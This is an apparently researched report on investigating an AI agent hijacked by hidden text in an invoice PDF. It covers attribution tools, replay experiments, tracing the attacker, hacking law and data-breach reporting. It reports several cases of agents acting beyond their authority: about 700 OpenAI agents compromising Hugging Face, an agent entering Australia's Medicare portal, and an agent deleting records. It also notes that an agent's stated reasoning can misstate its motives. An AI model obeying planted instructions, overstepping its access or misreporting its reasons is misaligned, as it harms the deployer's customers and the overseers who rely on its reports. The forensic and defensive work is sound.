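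Outsiders cannot see the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so the researchers fed GPT-5's input and output to a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and measured that model's attention. This method found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's outputs. An investigator could use the same approach when a developer has retired the original model, although it shows what influenced the substitute model rather than the original.

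Attackers can also split an instruction into pieces. Wang and colleagues tested instructions split into four pieces, and the top five passages included 77% to 87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset. Reporting ten passages raised the share to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the reported passages were not part of the attack.

AttnTrace reports its top five passages even when a document contains no attack. A detector can help by checking whether those passages contain instructions. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. On average, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of malicious ones. An older detector, DataSentinel, flagged every clean document in both of their long-document tests. Even a correct detection shows only that the file contained an instruction, which the agent may have ignored.

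### Published error rates

| Method | Test | Accuracy | False positives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint (Cai and colleagues) | 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent | Found 187 of 200 real influences | 16 of 200 scenarios without one | 0.25 seconds per step, plus about 457 tokens per what-if question |
| AgentTracer (Yao and colleagues) | 600 successful attacks among 9,000 ordinary tool calls, analysed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Found the exact entry point in 94% | 13 of 369 legitimate steps, in separate clean logs | No absolute figure |
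| Small-model system (Liu and colleagues) | 1,041 A3Bench questions about GPT-4.1's actions | Found the source in 64.5% | Not measured, since every question has a source | 7.4 seconds per question |
| AttnTrace (Wang and colleagues) | Three sets of long documents with planted instructions, using Llama-3.1-8B | Found 78–85% of malicious passages | 1–4% of the passages it named | 19–44 seconds per document |

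These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each team used different data and counted different things. However, Yao and colleagues ran eight methods on the same 100 attacks. AgentTracer found the exact entry point in 94 of them, and the next best, AgentArmor, in 76. Codex, a general-purpose coding agent that just read the logs, found it in 70. NeuroTaint detected 98 of the attacks but found the entry point in only 40. The researchers chose the data and had to rebuild some rival methods from published descriptions, so the comparison may favour AgentTracer.

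NeuroTaint's false alarm rate was 8% (16 in 200), so a search through 1,000 harmless runs would produce about 80 false suspects. An investigator should therefore work backwards from the known wire transfers and emails rather than scan a year of logs for anything suspicious.

### Removing the suspect text and running the agent again

The methods above identify a suspect. A replay tests whether it made a difference. The investigator repeats the task with and without the suspect text and counts how often the harmful action occurs:

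1. Rebuild the agent's input as it stood just before it read the invoice, using the same model version, instructions and settings.
2. Replace the real tools with dummies that return the saved results, so that no money or data leaves.
3. Run the agent many times with the original file.
4. Replace only the hidden text with something neutral, and run the agent the same number of times.
5. Compare how often the agent tries to send the wires.

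The investigator needs the exact hidden text that the software extracted from the PDF. A paraphrase is not enough, because Ye and colleagues found that an injection's style strongly affects whether it works.

One run of each kind is not enough either, because a hosted model can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). Small differences in how the provider's computers group and process requests can alter the result. Alternating the two kinds of run also helps, so that any change on the provider's side affects both.

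Shah's tool can also repeat the agent's decision at a single step and let the agent continue from there. This helps find the decision that led to the payment, which may come before the payment call. But repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome.

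When a failure requires two steps together, Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages how much each step adds across all combinations of the others. In an artificial case with two joint causes, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, against a correct total of 0.91, and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases and with dummy tools, so the results confirm the calculation but provide little evidence of its accuracy in a real incident.

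If the same instruction appears twice, removing one copy may not change what the agent does. When Wang and colleagues planted each instruction five times in their documents, a method that removed one passage at a time found only 13% to 18% of the malicious passages. The investigator should remove every copy at once, including any in the agent's memory.

Replays can also help separate the other explanations. *AgentSentry* (2026) runs four versions of the same moment, with the user's request either intact or masked and the tool result either original or cleaned. If the agent still orders the wires when the clerk's request is masked, but stops when the invoice is cleaned, the instruction came from the invoice. For model error, *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) counts a false statement as the root cause only if removing it and rerunning the agent changes a wrong answer to the correct one.

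### The distributor's replay

Suppose the investigator runs the distributor's agent 50 times with the hidden text and 50 times with neutral text instead. The agent sends the wires in 46 of the runs with the hidden text (92%) and in none of the runs with neutral text, a difference of 92 percentage points.

Another 100 runs would give slightly different counts, so the investigator should also report a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives 81% to 97% for the runs with the hidden text and 0% to 7% for those without it. Newcombe's method combines these into an interval for the difference:

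- Lower limit: 0.92 − √((0.92 − 0.812)² + (0.071 − 0)²) ≈ 0.79
- Upper limit: 0.92 + √((0.968 − 0.92)² + (0 − 0)²) ≈ 0.97

The hidden text therefore raised the chance that the agent would send the wires by 79 to 97 percentage points. With only five runs of each kind, the interval would be much wider, from 39 to 100 points, even if the agent sent the wires in all five runs with the text and in none of the five without it.

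The result is strong evidence that the hidden text caused the payments under the replayed conditions. The clerk's request, the settings and the model were the same in both sets of runs, so they cannot explain the difference. An ordinary model error should also have appeared in some of the clean runs. Even at the unfavourable ends of the two ranges, 81% with the text and 7% without it, the text would account for about 91% of the runs in which the agent sent the wires.

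The investigator could also change the account number in the hidden text and see whether the agent pays the new account. If it does, the agent is following that instruction and not merely reacting to an odd file.

The replay does not identify the author of the text or show that the real agent read it. To show that the agent read it, the investigator needs the execution log, with tool calls that match the bank's records. The replay also does not explain the leak of customer records, because the investigator counted only wire transfers and would need to count the emails separately. To test whether a lower approval limit would have prevented the loss, the investigator could run the replay again with a lower limit and the hidden text still in place. A court would still have to decide whether to admit any of these results.

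### Why real incidents are harder

The developer may have withdrawn the model version that the distributor was using. A newer version might ignore the hidden text in the invoice, but that would not rule out the text as the cause. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of expected influences that NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55%, partly because the stronger model resisted some of the attacks. If the newer version does send the wires, that supports the theory, although the evidence comes from a different model.

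*Several sessions or agents.* If the harmful text came from the agent's memory, replaying only the final session would reproduce the text's effect but not show where it came from. Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 45 attacks that crossed sessions. It found the entry point in more than 85% of them, but they considered the sample too small for a general conclusion. NeuroTaint missed two of 30 cases that crossed sessions or agents. In the Grok theft, an investigator would need logs from two companies, because neither company's logs would show the whole route.

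The published accuracy figures are likely to be higher than an investigator would achieve after a real incident, because the benchmarks are simpler. AgentTracer's main tests used only successful attacks with a known harmful action, and the attacks averaged about three steps. Every A3Bench question has a single agreed source. A real investigator may not know whether an attack took place and may have an incomplete log.

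An agent's written reasoning may misstate why it acted. For example, it may write that it is paying a supplier as requested when hidden text prompted the payment. AgentTracer reduces this risk by matching the reasoning to tool calls the agent made, but the match cannot show that the stated reason was the true one. If the distributor's log contains a line such as "the invoice tells me to email the customer list", the investigator should treat it as a lead and test it with a replay.

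## Identifying and pursuing the attacker

A replay can show that hidden text in an invoice caused the six wire transfers, but whoever sent the invoice may have known nothing about the text. The attacker may have used a supplier's hacked mailbox, somebody else's web page or a code package from a programmer's stolen account. The owner of the mailbox, page or account may then be another victim, and may have records that lead to the attacker.

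### From the text to a person

The distributor would start with the headers of the invoice email. It can trust the line its own mail server added, but a sender can forge the earlier ones. Many companies' servers also sign outgoing mail, so a valid signature from the supplier's domain would suggest that the invoice passed through the supplier's mail system. The investigator would then look for a hacked mailbox or an insider. The supplier's sign-in log might show a login from an unfamiliar internet address, and the hosting company that owns the address may know who rented it.

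| Trace | Who holds the records | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address behind a login | Mail provider, hosting company, internet provider | The attacker may have used a VPN or someone else's hacked computer |
| Account that sent or posted the text | Email service, social network, code repository | The account may be stolen, or opened under a false name |
| Address that received the 12,400 records | Its email provider | The attacker may have used it once and abandoned it |
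| Accounts that received the wires | The receiving banks | The holder may be a "money mule", who passes on stolen money for a fee, sometimes unknowingly |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | A public ledger for transfers, an exchange for customers' identities | The attacker may never use an exchange that checks identity |
| Wording or servers seen in other attacks | Other victims, security companies | Attackers copy published prompts and share servers |

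Most of these companies will not give customer details to a stranger who asks. In the United States, the distributor can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to send subpoenas before the defendant is identified. Federal law lets an email provider give a private litigant the subscriber's name and payment details, but generally not the contents of messages, which police can get with a warrant. English courts can issue a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires a company innocently involved in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. Getting records held in other countries often requires a treaty request by the police, which can take months.

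Anyone can watch cryptocurrency move between wallets on a public ledger, but linking a wallet to a person is harder. BeInCrypto published the address used in the Grok theft, which had a readable name attached, but people choose those names themselves. An exchange that checked the customer's identity before exchanging the coins for ordinary money would have better evidence.

Attackers' mistakes can also help identify them. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company SOCRadar reconstructed in November. Over nine days, the operator gave an AI agent 1,801 orders in misspelled French to attack more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. He left the orders on an open server, along with 10 GB of stolen data and his Telegram token, a code that gives access to an account or bot on the messaging service.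 He was directing his own agent rather than a hijacked one, but a hijacker could leave similar traces. The misspellings only narrow the list of suspects, but the token might lead investigators to an account with a phone number.

The same caution applies to links between attacks. If two companies find the same hidden sentence in their invoices, two attackers may have copied it separately from a security blog. If the sentences also name the same bank account, one attacker or group is probably behind both attacks.

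### Naming a state and naming a person

US intelligence agencies rate their confidence in their judgments as low, moderate or high. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning, so even a high-confidence judgment can be wrong. Security companies hedge similarly. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) told a House subcommittee about a "suspected PRC-nexus threat actor" that Google had tracked. "Nexus" means some connection to the People's Republic of China, which could be much looser than government employment, and "suspected" means that even this connection is unconfirmed.

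An analyst can use an attack's targets, tools and servers to link it to a state without knowing which individuals carried it out, but a court case needs a defendant. A civil claimant must show that the defendant was more likely than not responsible, and a prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. US prosecutors have charged named officers of foreign governments with hacking, but many of those officers have never appeared in court.

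Attributing the attack to a state may not help the distributor recover anything. Foreign states are generally immune from suits in US courts, which dismissed hacking claims against Ethiopia in 2017 and Russia in 2019. An insurer could also cite the attribution to deny coverage under an exclusion for state-backed attacks.

### Fraud and civil claims

Wire fraud is probably the simplest federal charge against the distributor's attacker. The prosecutor must prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate or international electronic communications to carry it out. The maximum sentence is usually 20 years. The crime lies in the scheme, and in *Neder v. United States* (1999) the Supreme Court said the government need not prove that a victim relied on the lie. This helps answer the possible objection that the text deceived only a piece of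 software. In English law, the Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false representations made to a machine.

The distributor can also sue the attacker for fraud and for conversion, which means taking or controlling someone else's property without permission. California allows a conversion claim for money if the claimant can identify a specific sum, as the distributor can with its six wires. Conversion is harder to claim for copied records because the distributor still has the originals. If it kept its customer list confidential, it might instead claim misappropriation of trade secrets. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* includes such misappropriation among the risks that prompt injection poses to companies.

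California also lets victims of some thefts claim three times their actual damages from anyone who knowingly receives the stolen property. For actual damages of $198,000, the claim would be $594,000, though the victim could collect that much only if the defendant had the money.

### Whether planting text counts as "access"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute, applies less clearly. It criminalizes several kinds of conduct and lets some victims sue.

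| Part of the CFAA | What it covers | Difficulty in the distributor's case |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information | Did the attacker enter the customer database, or only the agent? |
| (a)(4) | Unauthorized access that furthers a fraud and obtains something of value | The same question |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command, and intentionally causing damage without authorization | Requires no access, but "damage" means impairing data or a system, and copying records leaves them intact |

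The attacker emailed a file to the distributor, which accepts invoices by email, without ever logging in to its systems. The distributor's own agent then opened the database with valid credentials. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an undergraduate essay in the *Cornell Policy Review*, Khanna argues that this leaves a gap in the law. He relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a Georgia police sergeant used his own login to search a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. The Court described a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which a person either may or may not enter a given part of a system. On Khanna's reading, the attacker never enters the system himself, and the agent enters only the parts it is authorized to use.

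That reading gives little weight to whose permission opened the gates. The sergeant had his own permission, but the distributor never gave the attacker any. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has proposed a test for borrowed passwords that supports this distinction. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) says that someone who uses an account holder's credentials has authorization only when acting as the account holder's legal agent. An attacker who uses the distributor's credentials to rob it is plainly not its legal agent. But Kerr's test concerns authorization, so a prosecutor would still have to show that the attacker was the one who gained access.

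The closest appellate decision on that point can help either side. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for users, and won an order blocking it. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set the order aside. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the CFAA punishes access by a person, and that the user had accessed Amazon using the agent as a tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent the agent instructions, but that alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

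A defence lawyer would cite the last point, since the distributor's attacker also only sent instructions. The prosecutor would reply that Perplexity's instructions carried out a user's request, whereas nobody at the distributor asked the agent to email out customer records. If the agent is a tool, then the attacker was the person using it. Smith expressly did not decide whether a company could control an agent in such a way that the company itself gained entry.

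A prosecutor could also compare the hijacking to SQL injection, in which an attacker likewise sends text that the victim's system executes with its own privileges. Khanna notes that Kerr considers SQL injection unauthorized access. Lawfare has published an argument that manipulating an AI system can also be a crime under the CFAA. Federal criminal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. That rule would let a prosecutor treat the agent's database query as the attacker's own, although it may not help the distributor in a civil case.

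The first legal obstacle is that the Supreme Court did not decide in *Van Buren* whether the "gates" include contracts and policies or only technical barriers, and the hidden text broke no technical barrier. The second is that courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Smith applied this rule in Amazon's case even though it was civil.

The case for liability looks stronger when an attacker emails a file to a chosen company than when someone posts text on their own website and an unknown agent reads it. The person who posts the text sends nothing to the victim's computer and may not know the victim exists.

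California's hacking law may suit the distributor better. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" access to it, which describes a hijacker fairly well. Amazon's claim under that law also failed, but only because the user was the one accessing the site.

Under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it largely doesn't matter whether the attacker or the agent entered the system. Section 1 applies to a person who causes a computer to perform any function, intending to secure access to data and knowing that the access is unauthorized. Sending hidden text that makes an agent query a database fits this definition. The sender could argue that a company with a public inbox consents to receiving email. In 2006, the High Court rejected a similar argument from a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails, holding that the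 employer's implied consent did not cover messages meant to disrupt its system.

### Intent and the Senate hearing

On 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws fit AI agents poorly because those laws depend on human intent. He was discussing agents that had acted without an attacker. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in compromising Hugging Face during a test. Ohm said the published accounts would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in.

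Lawyers disagree about how far this protects the companies. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not pursue a CFAA charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argued that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents might do. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that no court had ruled on intent in a case where an AI system caused the intrusion.

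LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested changing the CFAA so that consumers could sue the developers and deployers of agents that carry out cyberattacks. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make agents' developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

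A person is behind a hijack, so the gap Ohm described should rarely protect the attacker. Johnson notes that people who use a bot for a criminal scheme can face charges themselves. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. They can use circumstantial evidence. An instruction written in white on a white page and containing the attacker's own account number is hard to explain innocently. Intent would be much harder to prove against a researcher testing agents, or a website owner who plants odd instructions to annoy people whose AI programs copy the site.

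As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known prosecution or civil judgment for hijacking an agent through prompt injection. Some cases may be sealed, or prosecutors may have charged such an attack as ordinary fraud without mentioning the technique. The nearest civil case is a 2025 complaint by OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, which accused its competitor Pathway Medical of using prompts to extract confidential instructions from OpenEvidence's system. That complaint concerned questions typed directly into a chatbot, not a hijacked agent.

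### Getting money from the attacker

A claimant may recover little from a lawsuit if the attacker moves the money before judgment. US federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment in an ordinary claim for damages, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999). They can, however, protect specific property that the claimant says it still owns. The distributor would therefore trace its wire transfers to a particular account and ask the court to treat the balance as the distributor's money. English courts have broader powers to freeze assets, and in *CMOC v Persons Unknown* (2018) the High Court froze the assets of then-unidentified email fraudsters worldwide.

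If prosecutors convict the attacker of wire fraud, the judge must order restitution of the victim's full property loss, regardless of the attacker's ability to pay. The distributor's property loss is the $198,000. The order would probably not cover most of its $340,000 in response costs, because the Supreme Court held in *Lagos v. United States* (2018) that restitution does not cover a victim's private investigation. The distributor could seek investigation costs in a civil CFAA claim, which requires at least $5,000 of loss and has a two-year time limit, but to win it would have to persuade the court that the attacker gained "access".

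Any of these orders may go unpaid. The attacker may live in a country that will not extradite him or enforce a US judgment, and a money mule may have kept only a small fee. Prosecutors can sometimes seize stolen funds and return them to victims, but several victims may have to share what is left. The Grok attacker returned most of the money without a judgment, possibly because token holders had learned who he was.

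If lawyers and tracing specialists charged the distributor $50,000, it would need a better than one-in-four chance of recovering the whole $198,000 to break even. Even if the odds are worse, a "John Doe" suit may be worth filing for its subpoenas. Records showing that an outsider received the money would help the distributor answer an insurer or vendor that blames the distributor's staff.

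## Deciding whether the leak must be reported, to whom and by when

The first deadline for reporting a leak can expire three days after a company learns of it. By then, the distributor has to decide whether the incident is legally a data breach, which company must report it and when the reporting period began. It does not need to know why the model followed the hidden text or who the attacker was, which can take months to find out.

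### Whether the leak is a breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it, so it probably applies to the data of the distributor's 2,100 EU customers. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that disclosure to anyone not authorised to receive the data can qualify, even if the incident didn't start with an outside attack.

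US state laws are usually narrower. California's law covers the unauthorized acquisition of computerized data, and applies to specific combinations such as a name with a Social Security number. New York's law also covers unauthorized access, so looking at the data can be enough. These differences matter most when no data leave the company:

| Incident | GDPR | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
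| A hijacked agent emails customer records to an attacker | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A hijacked agent collects the records, but a filter blocks the email | Arguable | Probably not a breach, because no outsider acquired the records | Arguable, because access can be enough |
| An agent deletes the only copy of the records by mistake | Breach | Probably not a breach | Probably not a breach |

The third row resembles the PocketOS deletion. Even a temporary loss of access can be a breach under the GDPR, though the company may not have to report it. The theft of the distributor's $288,000 would not by itself be a personal data breach under any of these laws.

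### The argument that the agent had permission

California requires notice to residents whose unencrypted information an "unauthorized person" acquired or probably acquired. The attacker is an unauthorized person, whatever permissions the agent had. The distributor's managers might argue that nothing unauthorized happened, because the agent had permission to query customer records and send email. The attacker may have a similar defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, where liability depends on who gained access to a computer, but reporting duties under breach laws also depend on who received the data.

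*Agentic artificial intelligence*, the February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), similarly lists prompt injection among the threats from unauthorised processing. Its examples include instructions hidden in a PDF, as in the distributor's case.

Another possible argument relies on an exception in many state laws. In California, it is not a breach if an "employee or agent" of a business acquires personal information in good faith for the business's purposes, as long as nobody then uses or discloses it without authorization. New York has a similar exception. But legislators were probably thinking of legal agents, not software.

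Even if a court accepted software as an "agent", the exception would probably not apply here. Sending records to a thief does not serve the distributor's purposes, and it is the kind of further disclosure that the exception rules out. Encrypting the database would not help either if the agent received readable records and emailed them unencrypted.

The question is harder if the email was blocked, because the agent has read thousands of records on an outsider's instruction but the records are still on the distributor's systems. The distributor could say that its agent acquired them without any unauthorized disclosure. A regulator could reply that the agent was carrying out the attacker's task, so it was not acting for the business. No court is known to have decided whether the exception covers software, or whether software can act in "good faith". The distributor would also have to check whether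 the records had passed to an outside tool or remained in a vendor's logs.

### Whether the harm is serious enough to report

Under the GDPR, the controller must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk of harm such as identity theft, fraud or financial loss. A criminal stole the data, so it is hard to call the risk unlikely, and the distributor should notify the EU regulators. Whether it must also write to the 2,100 people depends partly on what their records contain. A list of trade addresses poses less danger than bank details or copies of identity documents.

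California requires a company to give notice whether or not harm is likely, according to DWT's *California*, a law firm's summary of the statute. New York does not require notice to individuals if someone authorized to access the data disclosed it inadvertently and the company reasonably finds that misuse is unlikely. The distributor might describe its agent's email as inadvertent, but it could hardly claim that an attacker who asked for Social Security numbers was unlikely to misuse them.

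### Who has to report

Under EU and UK law, the *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, while a *processor* handles the data on its behalf. The distributor is the controller of its customer records. According to the AEPD, a company that supplies a whole agent as a service is normally a processor when it handles personal data for its client's purposes. The model developer would usually be another processor in the chain.

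The controller therefore has to notify the regulators, even if the vendor discovers the leak. secureagentics, a newsletter on agent security, reaches the same conclusion for the UK. Its example is a support agent that emails a customer's medical history to a stranger because of a prompt injection. It adds that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has suggested that suppliers may eventually have to take on more of the responsibility.

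If the vendor sees the hijack first, the process should run as follows:

1. The processor establishes that a breach has occurred. It does not assess the risk to individuals, because the controller must do that.
2. The processor tells the controller without undue delay, and sends further details as they emerge. If the same incident affected several customers, it must tell each of them.
3. The controller assesses the risk and notifies the regulator.

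The GDPR doesn't set a number of hours for a processor to notify the controller, so the contract should. A processor can also notify the regulator if the controller has authorised it, but the controller remains legally responsible. A vendor that used the customer records for its own purposes, such as training a model, could be a controller for that use and have its own duty to report.

US state laws similarly distinguish between the company that owns or licenses the data and a company that maintains it for them. In California, the platform provider would have to tell the distributor immediately after discovering the breach. The distributor would then have 30 days from that notice to tell the people affected, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025).

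### When the clock starts

The GDPR gives a controller 72 hours to report a breach after becoming "aware" of it. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller can investigate first, and may not yet count as aware while it does so. But it must start promptly, and the EDPB expects the investigation to be short in all but exceptional cases. A company that leaves an alert unread could violate its duty to notify.

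When the distributor's staff notice the missing money, they have a reason to investigate but do not yet know about the leak. The distributor becomes aware of the leak when someone opens the execution log and finds an email with 12,400 customer records attached. It may still suspect a model error rather than a hijack, but either could have caused an unauthorised disclosure, so it cannot wait for a replay of the incident before it starts counting the time allowed for reporting.

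In principle, a controller becomes aware of a breach when its processor reports it. But the Irish regulator took a stricter view when it fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000 in 2020. Its processor, Twitter's US company, had identified a possible breach by 3 January 2019 but did not tell the Irish company until 7 January. The regulator decided that the Irish company should have known by 3 January because it was responsible for having an effective reporting process. The decision may be less relevant to an independent vendor, since the two companies belonged to the same group, but a deployer still should not assume that a vendor's delay gives it extra time to report.

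Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital counts as knowing about a breach once an employee or legal agent knows, or would have known with reasonable diligence. If its software vendor is its legal agent, the hospital's time to report can start when the vendor discovers the leak, even if the hospital hasn't been told. If the vendor is an independent contractor, the time usually starts when the vendor tells the hospital.

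News of an intrusion can take months to reach the organisation affected. In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to the government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June 2026, but the responsible department learned of it by email on 10 September, 84 days later, according to White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. Nobody had hijacked the agent, but the department still could not assess or report the intrusion until it knew about it.

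### When the logs cannot show which records leaked

The distributor knows that 12,400 records left because it has the outgoing email. If the email were gone, and the database log recorded a query on the customer table but not the rows it returned, the distributor would have to decide how many records it could reasonably believe had left. A missing log entry does not prove that nobody read a file, as the gaps in Microsoft's Copilot audit logs showed.

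In that situation, the distributor should start with every record that the query could have reached and exclude records only on positive evidence, such as a limit on the size of outgoing emails. The legal tests point in that direction:

- *GDPR:* The controller can give approximate numbers and complete its report in stages. To avoid reporting at all, it has to be able to show that a risk to people is unlikely.
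- *California:* A reasonable belief that an unauthorized person acquired the data is enough to require notice.
- *New York:* The company can consider signs that someone viewed, copied, used or altered the data.
- *HIPAA:* An impermissible use or disclosure counts as a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that it compromised the information.

Regulators anticipate incomplete answers. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), a draft form for use across the EU, lets a company say that data probably leaked but that it has no evidence of a leak, or that it cannot determine how many people the breach affected. In an incomplete first report, the company can also mark the cause "to be determined".

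None of the 23 incident types named on the form mentions AI. The distributor could choose "data exfiltration" and, once it has evidence of the hidden text, give the cause as external and malicious. "Personal data sent by mistake" would be a poor choice, although it may look right to someone who knows only that the agent sent an email. If the distributor chose it, an insurer or opponent could later quote it against the distributor.

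The form is not yet in general use. Its consultation closed on 5 August 2026, and the consultation notice, *Template for personal data breach notification* (EDPB, 2026), leaves the start date to be decided later. Until the form is in use, the distributor has to use each national authority's own form.

### Duties and deadlines

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Does it apply to the distributor? |
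|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | National data protection authority | 72 hours after the controller becomes aware, where feasible | Yes, for 2,100 people |
| GDPR Article 34 | A breach likely to create a high risk | People affected | Without undue delay | Depends on what the EU records contain |
| California | Unauthorized acquisition of unencrypted personal information | Residents affected, and the Attorney General if there are more than 500 | 30 days after discovery; copy to the Attorney General within 15 days of telling residents | Yes, for 3,900 people |
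| New York | Unauthorized access to or acquisition of private information | Residents affected, Attorney General, Department of State and state police | 30 days after discovery | Yes, if any customers live there |
| HIPAA | A breach of unsecured health information | Patients and the US health department; also the media if more than 500 people in one state are affected | No later than 60 days after discovery; the department accepts annual reports of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people | No, because it does not handle health records for a provider or insurer |
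| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that is material to a public company | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | No, if it is privately owned |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | A significant incident at a company in a listed sector | National cyber authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | No, assuming it has no EU establishment |
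| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident affecting a digital product | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours and notification in 72 hours, followed by a final report | No, but it may apply to the vendor |
| AI Act Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days at most, or 2 or 10 days for the gravest incidents | No, because this duty falls on providers of high-risk systems |

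California's 30-day limit took effect on 1 January 2026 under the California Legislature's *SB 446*, which also added the 15-day limit for the copy to the Attorney General. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* explains that a company can take longer if the police need the delay, or if it needs time to determine the scope of the breach and restore the system. Poor logs might therefore justify some extra time in California. New York removed its similar exception for determining the scope when it adopted a 30-day limit in December 2024.

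JD Supra's *California Imposes New Data Breach Notification Requirements* lists Colorado, Florida, Maine, New York and Washington as other states with a 30-day deadline. Many other states require notice as quickly as possible but don't set a number of days. The distributor has 6,400 affected customers outside California, in other states, and needs their addresses to finish its list of duties.

Applying the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) row would take more judgment if the distributor were a public company. Its direct loss of $538,000 is about 0.9% of its annual revenue, but investors might care more about the leak's effect on customers. The distributor would have to decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident was material and, if it was, file within four business days of that decision.

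### Reports by the vendor

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. They apply to manufacturers of hardware and software on the EU market, so the platform provider might have to report a hijack even though its customer does not. An agent that customers install as a program is probably a product under the Act, but one that runs only as a service on the provider's servers often falls outside it.

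The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent's tendency to obey hidden text in invoices fits this definition. But every agent built on a language model has this tendency to some degree, and a vendor could argue that the legislators meant specific, fixable defects. The vendor's final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For prompt injection, that measure may only reduce the problem.

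Article 73 of the AI Act is less likely to apply to the distributor, because its agent is probably not a high-risk system. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. That duty could apply after a large attack that caused deaths or disrupted critical infrastructure, but probably not after the theft of one company's customer list.

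### Pending changes in the EU and United States

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would extend the GDPR's deadline for notifying the regulator from 72 to 96 hours and require notification only of breaches likely to create a high risk. According to Conventus Law, companies would report under several laws through a single entry point, with transitional arrangements until it is ready. A report of a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act could also satisfy NIS2 if it contained the required information. The proposal is separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

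The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported the longer deadline and higher threshold in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The proposal was still moving through the legislature that summer. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, was a compromise draft, and Parliament's committees had a draft report in June. Governments were also discussing a national entry point for reports, according to a Council of the EU agenda. Until a change takes effect, the distributor should follow the 72-hour deadline.

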